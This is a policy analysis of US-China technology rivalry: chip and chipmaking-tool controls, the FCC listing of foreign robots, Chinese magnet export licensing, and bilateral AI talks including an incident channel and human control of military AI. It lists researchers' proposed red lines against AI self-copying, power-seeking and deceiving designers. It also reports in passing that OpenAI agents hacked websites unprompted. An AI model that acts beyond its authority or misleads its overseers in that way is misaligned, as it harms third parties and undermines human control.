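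The case for controlling chipmaking tools and memory is stronger than the case for controlling finished chips. Chinese engineers can make up for slower chips by linking more of them, but only if they have enough chips. Huawei's shortages come from manufacturing, where the restrictions on lithography and high-bandwidth memory apply. China may eventually overcome both restrictions, and CXMT's nine-month profit of 132 billion yuan will help pay for the attempt, but building chipmaking machines takes much longer than redesigning a chip.

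There is less evidence that the controls spoil talks about AI risks. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026, by contrast, Xi received Trump three days after the release of the rule on rented chips. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved. The two governments can evidently argue about chips and discuss risks in the same week. However, agreeing on a principle is easy, and Beijing might be much less cooperative if Washington asked to inspect its data centres, since it could suspect that the Americans wanted to find out which chips were in them.

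### Chips as payment for safety

The US government has repeatedly used its controls as bargaining tools. It linked the resumption of H20 sales to China's supply of magnets. In November 2025, as part of trade negotiations with Beijing, it suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). It also wanted a share of the money from H20 and H200 sales.

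Neither government has announced a deal in which China received chips in return for a promise about AI safety. The January 2026 rule, an obvious place for such a deal, requires tests of the chips' performance and checks on who uses them, but no tests of whether the models trained on them are dangerous. Bessent has treated chips and AI safety as separate subjects, insisting that the promise of human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

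Such a deal would be difficult to arrange now. Beijing is keeping H200s out of its own market, so offering to license them won't win many concessions. It would probably concede more for Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory or advanced lithography machines. But those are the products Washington most wants to withhold, and once they were delivered, it could not take them back if China broke its promise.

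## US barriers to Chinese robots and Chinese controls on magnets

The United States has kept new models of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs off its market since July 2026. China has required export licences since April 2025 for many of the strong magnets used in the motors of robot joints. The American rule gives US humanoid makers a reason to stop buying foreign actuators, but the Chinese rule makes it harder for them to get the magnets they need to build their own.

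### The listing of July 2026

Most electronic devices need an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and its rules forbid authorising anything on that list. The FCC must add equipment when national security agencies determine that it poses such a risk, but can't add any on its own initiative. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC such a determination on 27 July 2026, and the next day the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

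The oldest entries on the list name Chinese companies such as Huawei. The robot entry names no company or country. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, which gives the definition in full, it covers a machine that:

- moves on the ground and works at a distance from a human operator;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
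- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection.

The FCC's Covered List entry for foreign-produced advanced robotic devices includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and warehouse carriers. The agency's guidance adds robot vacuums and robot lawn mowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Fixed industrial arms, road vehicles and medical devices are exempt. Drones have had their own entry since December 2025.

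A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test from American procurement law. A company must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. By McKinsey's estimate of actuator costs, a humanoid built in Texas with imported actuators and otherwise American parts would reach at most 60% and fail the test.

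The test does little about magnets, however, because it generally counts only the parts that go directly into the product. An actuator made in Ohio around a Chinese magnet can still count as American. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes what may be a larger gap, which is that procurement law waives the 65% requirement for commercially available off-the-shelf products. If the FCC accepts that waiver for robots, a company could assemble mostly Chinese parts in the United States and sell the robots freely. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's detailed account, doesn't mention the waiver and advises companies to do the cost calculation.

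### Robots already on the market, and exceptions

The listing applies only to new models. People can keep using the robots they own, and shops can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Under a waiver that lasts until at least January 2029, manufacturers may send these robots software updates that fix security flaws or maintain compatibility with other software. Manufacturers can't make hardware changes that need a new authorisation. Unitree can therefore keep selling an authorised robot dog, but not its successor, and the ban will have more effect as the old models become outdated.

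The FCC could still withdraw this protection. Its October 2025 order allows it to stop sales of equipment it authorised earlier, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the FCC has proposed doing so for some "military-grade" drones.

A manufacturer can also ask the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, for a Conditional Approval. It has to disclose its owners and a list of parts, and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The first approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots (Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*). By late October, four American companies and a South Korean one had also received approvals,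 according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). None of the seven is Chinese, and Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, regardless of what it promises to build in the United States.

So few robots pass the 65% test that even American start-ups needed exemptions from the rule against foreign robots. Large companies have needed them too. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver in October for automated vehicles in its American chip factories, to prevent possible disruptions.

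### How strong is the security case?

The determination, as the FCC quotes it, argues that relying on foreign robots leaves the United States with a fragile supply chain, and that hostile actors could use networked robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The second argument involves three claims that need different evidence: that the robots have flaws, that someone could shut them down from abroad, and that the Chinese government has used them.

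The determination cites three published reports of real security flaws, described in The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). In one, researchers gained full control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs, and found that an attack could spread from one robot to others nearby. Another concerns a remote-access service on Unitree's older Go1 dog that could have let an outsider take control of it. In the third, a researcher found in early 2026 that he could reach the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots not made by Unitree, reportedly as many as 7,000.

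The Spanish security company Alias Robotics reported in 2025 that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. This is a serious failure of disclosure, but the finding doesn't show who read the data or that anyone used it for spying.

Unitree blamed the Go1 problem on intruders who had misused another company's remote-access service, and said it had shut the service down. After the September 2025 findings on its newer models, it acknowledged security and network problems and said it had completed most of the fixes. Customers would need independent tests to know whether the fixes work, since Unitree wrote the faulty software too.

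A manufacturer could in principle shut down almost any robot that accepts updates over the internet by sending an update that disables it. American machines have the same vulnerability. In 2022, Russian soldiers who took John Deere farm machines from a dealer in Ukraine found that someone had locked the machines remotely. No one has published a case of a Chinese company remotely disabling robots in the United States.

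There is no public proof of state use either. The three reports describe only what researchers managed to do. The lack of proof matters less when deciding whether to allow a robot into a power station than it would in court, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and Unitree might be unable to refuse an order or disclose it. The capability alone is a reasonable ground for keeping a robot out of a sensitive site, but excluding it from less sensitive places, such as gardens, requires a stronger argument.

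A House hearing in March 2026 also examined Chinese robots. Its witnesses included competitors of Unitree, who understand the machines well but would gain customers if Washington barred Unitree from the US market. Their claims about flaws that independent researchers can reproduce deserve more weight than their predictions about what Beijing will order Unitree to do.

The ban fits the security evidence poorly in one respect. The existing models in which the flaws were found can stay on the market if the FCC had already authorised them, while a new Unitree robot can't enter even if it has no flaws. A mandatory security test would deal with careless programming more directly, and it would also apply to American robots. But a test can only cover the software installed at the time, so it offers little protection against a manufacturer that later sends a harmful update. This is the best reason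 for judging a robot by where it comes from.

If that is the worry, the rule should treat China differently from Sweden. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars does this by applying to companies and technology linked to China or Russia. The robot listing covers every foreign country but exempts companies that promise to build American factories. That makes sense as industrial policy, but making a robot mower in the United States doesn't by itself make it harder to hack.

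### Government purchases and tariffs

The listing doesn't affect federal purchases, so a federal agency could in theory still buy a new Chinese robot that a household can't, unless another law stops it. In 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese ground robots. None of the accounts of the listing cited here mentions such a ban already in force.

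Tariffs are also undecided. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The department concluded that the United States imports most types of robots, makes less of this equipment than it uses, and leaves some of its production capacity idle (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery*, 2026). On 28 October 2026 Trump accepted these findings but ordered negotiations with trading partners instead of tariffs. His officials must report on the talks by about 26 April 2027, and he may then impose tariffs or quotas, or subsidise American production (Mintz, *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics*, 2026).

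The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* reports that this was the third such investigation in three months to end in talks. The caution is understandable, because a tariff would apply to the fixed arms that the FCC did not restrict. American factories buy many of those arms from Japan and Europe, and taxing them would slow the automation that the administration wants. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) suggests that the August tariff on drones may provide a model, because it offers relief to companies with an approved plan to produce in America.

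### How China licenses magnets

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add in small amounts to keep magnets strong when they get hot, but not neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets. A joint that lifts heavy loads all day heats up, so a humanoid robot built for factory work needs these heat-resistant magnets more than one that greets visitors.

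The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but the foreign buyer has to provide much of the information. The application includes the contract, a description of the product, and a statement from the final user about what it will do with the magnets. Buyers therefore have to reveal customers and products to a foreign government that may favour their competitors. The commerce ministry has up to 45 working days to decide. In December 2025 China began issuing general licences, which let some exporters make repeated shipments to a customer for a year without a new application each time.

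The controls quickly affected industry. In May 2025 Chinese magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. In the best-known case among robot makers, Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that the licensing had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not go into weapons. Less is known about smaller robot companies, which rarely report their supplies. Exports had recovered by late summer.

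American humanoid makers need very few magnets at present. Analysts commonly assume about 3.5 kilograms for each humanoid:

- 800 robots (roughly Tesla's 2025 total, on Counterpoint's figures) × 3.5 kg = 2.8 tonnes

China exported about 6,000 tonnes of magnets in August 2025. At current production levels, a robot maker could store a year's supply in a small room if it got a licence for one large order. But making a million humanoids a year would require 3,500 tonnes, too much to hide from licensing officials or to replace quickly from elsewhere.

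### The October 2025 extension and its suspension

In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls, along with some processing and battery technology. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made on American equipment. Under that rule, a Japanese magnet maker might have needed Beijing's permission to supply a customer in Texas.

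China suspended these measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, it extended the pause by two months (Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Two weeks later it did the same for an older ban on selling certain minerals to the United States. The suspensions have different dates, and some controls were never suspended. The table draws on Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

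| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them | In force |
| Extension, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, some technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
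| Ban on sales to US military users, December 2024 | Dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses | In force |

The control in the first row matters most to a robot maker, and the truce has not removed it. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said the same of the minerals, telling VOA that "general licensing requirements remain" (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The ban on military users could also apply to a company that sells robots to both warehouses and the Pentagon.

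### Speed, evasion and cost

China's magnet licensing works much faster than the FCC's listing. Carmakers were short of magnets within weeks, because few keep large stocks and a motor can't run without them. The FCC's listing took legal effect at once, but Unitree's American customers could buy the same robots in August as in July. The listing's main effect will come in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese companies have newer models to sell. Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, says the companies are concerned about future products.

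Both restrictions can be evaded. Magnets are small, and a dealer in a third country can pass them on. The October extension would have made this illegal under Chinese law for many products, but it is suspended. A buyer can also legally avoid the magnet licence by importing a complete motor, because the April 2025 rules cover magnets and materials but not the machines that contain them. That suits Beijing, since the work of making the motor stays in China. Importing motors is the easiest way for American robot makers to avoid the Chinese rule, but a robot with imported actuators fails the FCC's test.

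A Chinese company would find it hard to bring thousands of unauthorised humanoids into American shops and workplaces undetected, because customers and competitors could report them. But it can still sell components, because the listing doesn't cover an actuator or a battery sold separately. It might also supply parts to an American assembler, if the off-the-shelf waiver applies. The ban will probably cut sales of finished Chinese robots far more than it cuts American use of Chinese parts.

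China's export licensing hurts China mainly in the long run, because each interruption gives customers a reason to invest in other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China can restrict exports several times before doing so becomes less effective. Estimates of China's share of rare-earth refining run from about 70%, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), to more than 90%, in Global Rift.

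US barriers to Chinese robots hurt the United States sooner than China. American laboratories and start-ups use cheap Unitree robots for research, and will have to work with ageing models or buy more expensive ones. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts for a humanoid cost nearly three times as much without Chinese suppliers. American manufacturers may benefit from a protected market, as Chinese carmakers did, but protection from better competitors can also make companies slower to improve. China has lost little so far, since most of its humanoids go to domestic customers.

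### What the truces changed

The November 2025 deal shows that each government will make concessions when the other can hurt it. China suspended the October controls and its minerals ban, and promised general licences for materials such as gallium and graphite. The United States held off a further 100% tariff that was due to start that month. Much of what the two sides held back had not yet taken effect, so they were partly withdrawing threats rather than lifting existing restrictions, but the minerals ban had been in force for almost a year.

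Both countries kept the power to impose restrictions. China left the April licensing in place throughout, and the United States added the robot listing in July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. China's commerce ministry promised to "resolutely retaliate", and analysts expected China to use rare earths, according to bne IntelliNews' *China leads global humanoid robot investment race* (2026). In November China extended the suspension instead. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing has to hold off on rare earths because it needs Trump's goodwill to stop further US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

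The truce has also become shorter, from a year under the first suspension to two months under the second. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China said it reserved the right to respond. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December. Ng reports that their earlier meetings produced a Board of Trade and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, but neither government has said that robots are part of these talks.

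The robot listing would be legally easy to narrow as part of a deal, because no vote in Congress is needed. The Department of War can approve a whole class of devices, and the FCC would then amend the list. The FCC narrowed its drone listing within two weeks. China could respond just as easily by giving American robot makers general licences for magnets. But the US government has declared all these robots an unacceptable security risk. If it exempted Chinese ones in exchange for magnets, with no change in their software, it would be admitting that it could accept the risk in return for a trade concession.

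## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have made each other several promises about AI since 2024, most of them to hold talks. The few that restrict anything concern military decisions, and neither government has offered the other a way to verify compliance. Two older arrangements, on scientific research and on hacking, give some idea of how such promises turn out.

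### Two precedents

On 31 January 1979, a month after the two countries established diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. It bound both governments but required little of them. It allowed government agencies to set up joint projects, each with its own terms. In a well-known project from the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed the pregnancies of almost 250,000 women in China and showed that folic acid pills greatly reduce the risk of severe defects of the brain and spine. Such projects needed no inspectors, because each side could see whether the other was doing its share of the work.

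The governments renewed the agreement about every five years without much argument until 2023. That June, a few months after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Republican members of the House committee on China urged the State Department to let the agreement expire. They cited a joint weather project that had launched balloons. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice by six months, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a narrower five-year version that December. It covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Joint government research on AI safety would therefore probably need a separate agreement.

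The promise about hacking dates from September 2015, when Xi visited Barack Obama in Washington. Each government agreed not to carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so a government could still steal fighter jet plans for its air force, but not airliner designs for its aircraft makers. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how each side handled the other's complaints, and a hotline would deal with cases that officials couldn't settle. The promise had no legal force, but it was backed by the threat of US sanctions. That April, Obama had signed an order that let him freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their thefts, and his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

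The American cybersecurity company FireEye reported in June 2016 that network intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the military and American measures, such as the 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers, had also contributed. Some of the hackers may simply have become better at hiding.

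By 2018 the American government believed the theft had resumed. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less to lose by annoying Washington.

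The 2015 cyber commitment seems to have had some effect for two or three years, partly because of the threat of sanctions and partly because companies that suspected a break-in could often confirm it by hiring investigators to examine their computers. The main promises on AI are harder to check because they concern how American and Chinese generals decide to fire weapons, which outsiders cannot examine.

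### Government talks and texts in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met for a day in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese team. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither side announced a date for a second round, and none had taken place by the time Biden left office.

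The two countries did better at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI that year. The United States proposed one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China proposed one in July on helping developing countries build up their own AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

The resolutions did not require either government to stop doing anything. The July resolution encourages a "fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Beijing could cite that phrase against chip controls, but Washington evidently thought it harmless. The resolutions are useful mainly as a record of language both governments have accepted, for example on testing systems before release and managing risks throughout their use.

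Biden and Xi made the most specific promise of that year at their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. They didn't sign a joint document, but each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it.

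The nuclear statement covers the decision to use a weapon, but not software that detects a launch, estimates where the missiles are heading or recommends a response. A president could therefore make the decision personally and still base it entirely on a machine's mistaken warning. The promise is easy to keep, since neither country is known to have wanted a computer that could launch missiles by itself. Both are probably keeping it, though neither can prove that to the other. Neither government has made public any further talks on nuclear weapons and AI that resulted from the statement.

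### The limits that scientists proposed

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "track two". The participants can propose things their governments haven't approved, and the governments can ignore them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a joint glossary because Americans and Chinese were using the same terms to mean different things. Gong Ke, the Chinese strategist who spoke in Hong Kong in December 2026, was still asking the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

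A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), proposed five "red lines". No AI system, they wrote, should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
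- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Three of these limits are demanding because they apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. OpenAI's agents have since hacked into websites without being told to, so at least some models have probably crossed the limit on cyberattacks or come close. The proposal also doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as serious, or what test would show that a model can mislead its designers "consistently".

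When the group met in Venice in September 2024, it asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together and to require developers to show that their models are safe before the models pass certain levels of capability. Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted the five red lines, but the danger in the first has come up in later arguments, including Gao Wen's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals and Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement.

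Some participants in unofficial talks want to begin below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) that federal cooperation might be slow, but California could try out rules first and build trust (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). California has signed climate memoranda with Chinese authorities. The idea matters more in California than it would in another state because most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there, but California has no authority over export controls, nuclear weapons or the army.

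### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), gives figures for aircraft (an initial 200 from Boeing) and farm goods (at least $17 billion a year) but contains no commitment on AI. The two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", to set up boards for trade and investment, and to meet again in Washington in the autumn.

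The AI talks began on the weekend before that visit, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent proposed the alert system on Sunday, 20 September, and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept. Beijing's summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of trade consultations.

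China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although they had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas the treasury secretary and vice-premier who handle the trade negotiations lead this dialogue. They have direct access to their presidents and can settle matters quickly. But because they negotiate AI safety and tariffs on the same schedule, a dispute over one can delay the other. Bessent, who negotiates with Beijing about AI risks, also heads the department that helped write the November rule on rented chips, which restricts China's access to AI.

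Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as writing before the September summit that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi spoke instead of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The outcome suited both leaders, since the summit created two procedures but placed no limits on the technology itself.

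The two governments published their results separately on 26 September. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text's passage on AI. China's foreign ministry issued a statement, which The Straits Times quotes, and Xinhua published a short dispatch, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

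| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry and Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The two texts match closely apart from the dispute over "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or names the offices that would run it.

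The difference over the date became important later, though it looked trivial in September. The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, a conversation between the presidents would fulfil the promise. Xinhua wrote of the next "round", which suggests a separate meeting between officials.

The Chinese negotiators seem to have seen September as a beginning. One person involved told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specific questions in November. The account lists three subjects. The governments would discuss how to classify AI risks, starting with what makes a risk "major" and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country doesn't report one. They would also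 allow other countries to join the discussion.

This agenda is more ambitious than either official text, especially in suggesting consequences for failing to report, but it is only a state-media account of what one side wanted. Bessent gave the American version in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Both versions cover incidents, but Bessent did not mention penalties or bringing in other countries.

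### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne carries three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
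- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are quite different rules. If a general approved a two-day attack in which several hundred drones chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third version because the general launched the operation. It would break the first because the drones would make military decisions with no person involved. It would break the second if each strike counts as a major action, but not if only the attack as a whole does.

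Bessent almost certainly didn't mean the first version literally, because the US and Chinese navies both have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. The weaker versions seem closer to what a government would accept, but they might permit most of the autonomous weapons that governments have been debating in Geneva. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether approving an operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack, which the US government hasn't answered.

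The understanding is weaker in form than the Lima statement. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

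*Доналд Тръмп: Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“* (2026), a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa, gives a fuller, Chinese-sourced account. In this account, Trump called for more cooperation in farm goods, energy and AI, and both presidents agreed to draw up a plan of action for stable relations. It doesn't mention the military understanding either.

China hasn't contradicted Bessent, and he is unlikely to have invented the conversation. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with everything Bessent described. Most likely, the presidents agreed in broad terms and Bessent made the agreement sound more definite on television. Beijing's silence leaves it free to accept or reject his version later. Trump added to the uncertainty. On the day Fox News reported that he and Xi both wanted regulations, he told the other APEC leaders that he opposed any international ones, according to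 Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Even a written promise would need more detail to affect what armies do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. If nobody specifies which decisions must stay with people, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also complains that too few concrete scenarios exist for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators would struggle to identify which decisions matter most.

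Still, the understanding has some value. Unlike the Lima statement, it covers more than nuclear weapons, and it comes from an administration that has voted against UN resolutions on military AI. An American or Chinese official who wants a stricter internal rule can now cite their president. But so far there is no text that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

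The public record up to early December doesn't establish that it did. These are the main reports:

- On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.
- On 24 November Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, appeared with a caption that still gave the next dialogue as due in November.
- A Taiwanese newspaper report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave a date, 27 November, and said that both sides had confirmed it.
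- In early December Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

United Daily News announced the meeting in advance, so its article does not confirm that the meeting took place. It said the two teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants in person and online, within the framework of the trade consultations, which suggests real preparation. But meetings between Washington and Beijing are often postponed, and the last week of November was a bad one for the trade talks because Washington announced its plan for a 20% tariff two days before the date the newspaper gave.

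A week after 27 November, it was still unclear whether He and Bessent had met again that day as planned. Chinese state media reported their September talks in Manhattan within a day, and a similar announcement would have followed another meeting. Lower-level officials could have met without publicity, but a postponement seems more likely.

Whether either side broke a promise depends on the wording. Washington kept its promise if the Shenzhen summit counts as the "exchange" in the American text. United Daily News also reports that the two sides had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December. Under the Chinese wording, however, a round that did not take place in November is late. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm in itself, but the detailed work on incidents was supposed to happen in that round.

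The incident channel also appears to have been agreed but not yet set up. Neither government has announced that it is open, said who would answer, or reported testing it. In his November speech, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. In December, Gong was still urging them to put the mechanism into practice and decide which incidents to report, which suggests it was not yet working.

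Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter, opened about ten weeks after the two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 specifying the cable route and equipment. The AI channel had no published specification about ten weeks after the September summit. However, Washington and Beijing have a harder task, because they want to agree on which events require a message, while the superpowers in 1963 only had to agree on how to send one.

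### The armed forces and the Miami summit

Contacts between the two militaries have been easier to follow. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, on working-level arrangements such as the crisis memorandum promised in September. He saw them as an effort to make stability more durable than the personal relationship between two leaders.

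Two groups of officers have since met, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). One, on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The other, on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December. The newspaper attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

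Although these talks don't focus on AI, they could matter more for military AI than the civilian dialogue does. An autonomous boat or aircraft that misjudges a situation is likely to do so in the waters around Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and the officers in these groups would have to explain the incident to each other. Even a memorandum that only treated unmanned vessels and aircraft like crewed ones would be useful, but neither government has said whether the draft does so.

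Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up most of their time, since the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as VOA reports. On AI, the meeting could produce a signed military memorandum, a written version of what Bessent described, or a firm date for the delayed dialogue. The table shows where matters stood in early December.

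| Arrangement | Form | Written text | Means of checking | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology agreement, 1979, renewed 2024 | Binding agreement | Yes, signed | Agencies see each other's work in joint projects | In force for basic research, without AI |
| Promise against commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Political commitment | Yes, in each government's account | Ministers' meetings, and victims' own investigations | Intrusions fell, partly beforehand; the US alleged violations by 2018 |
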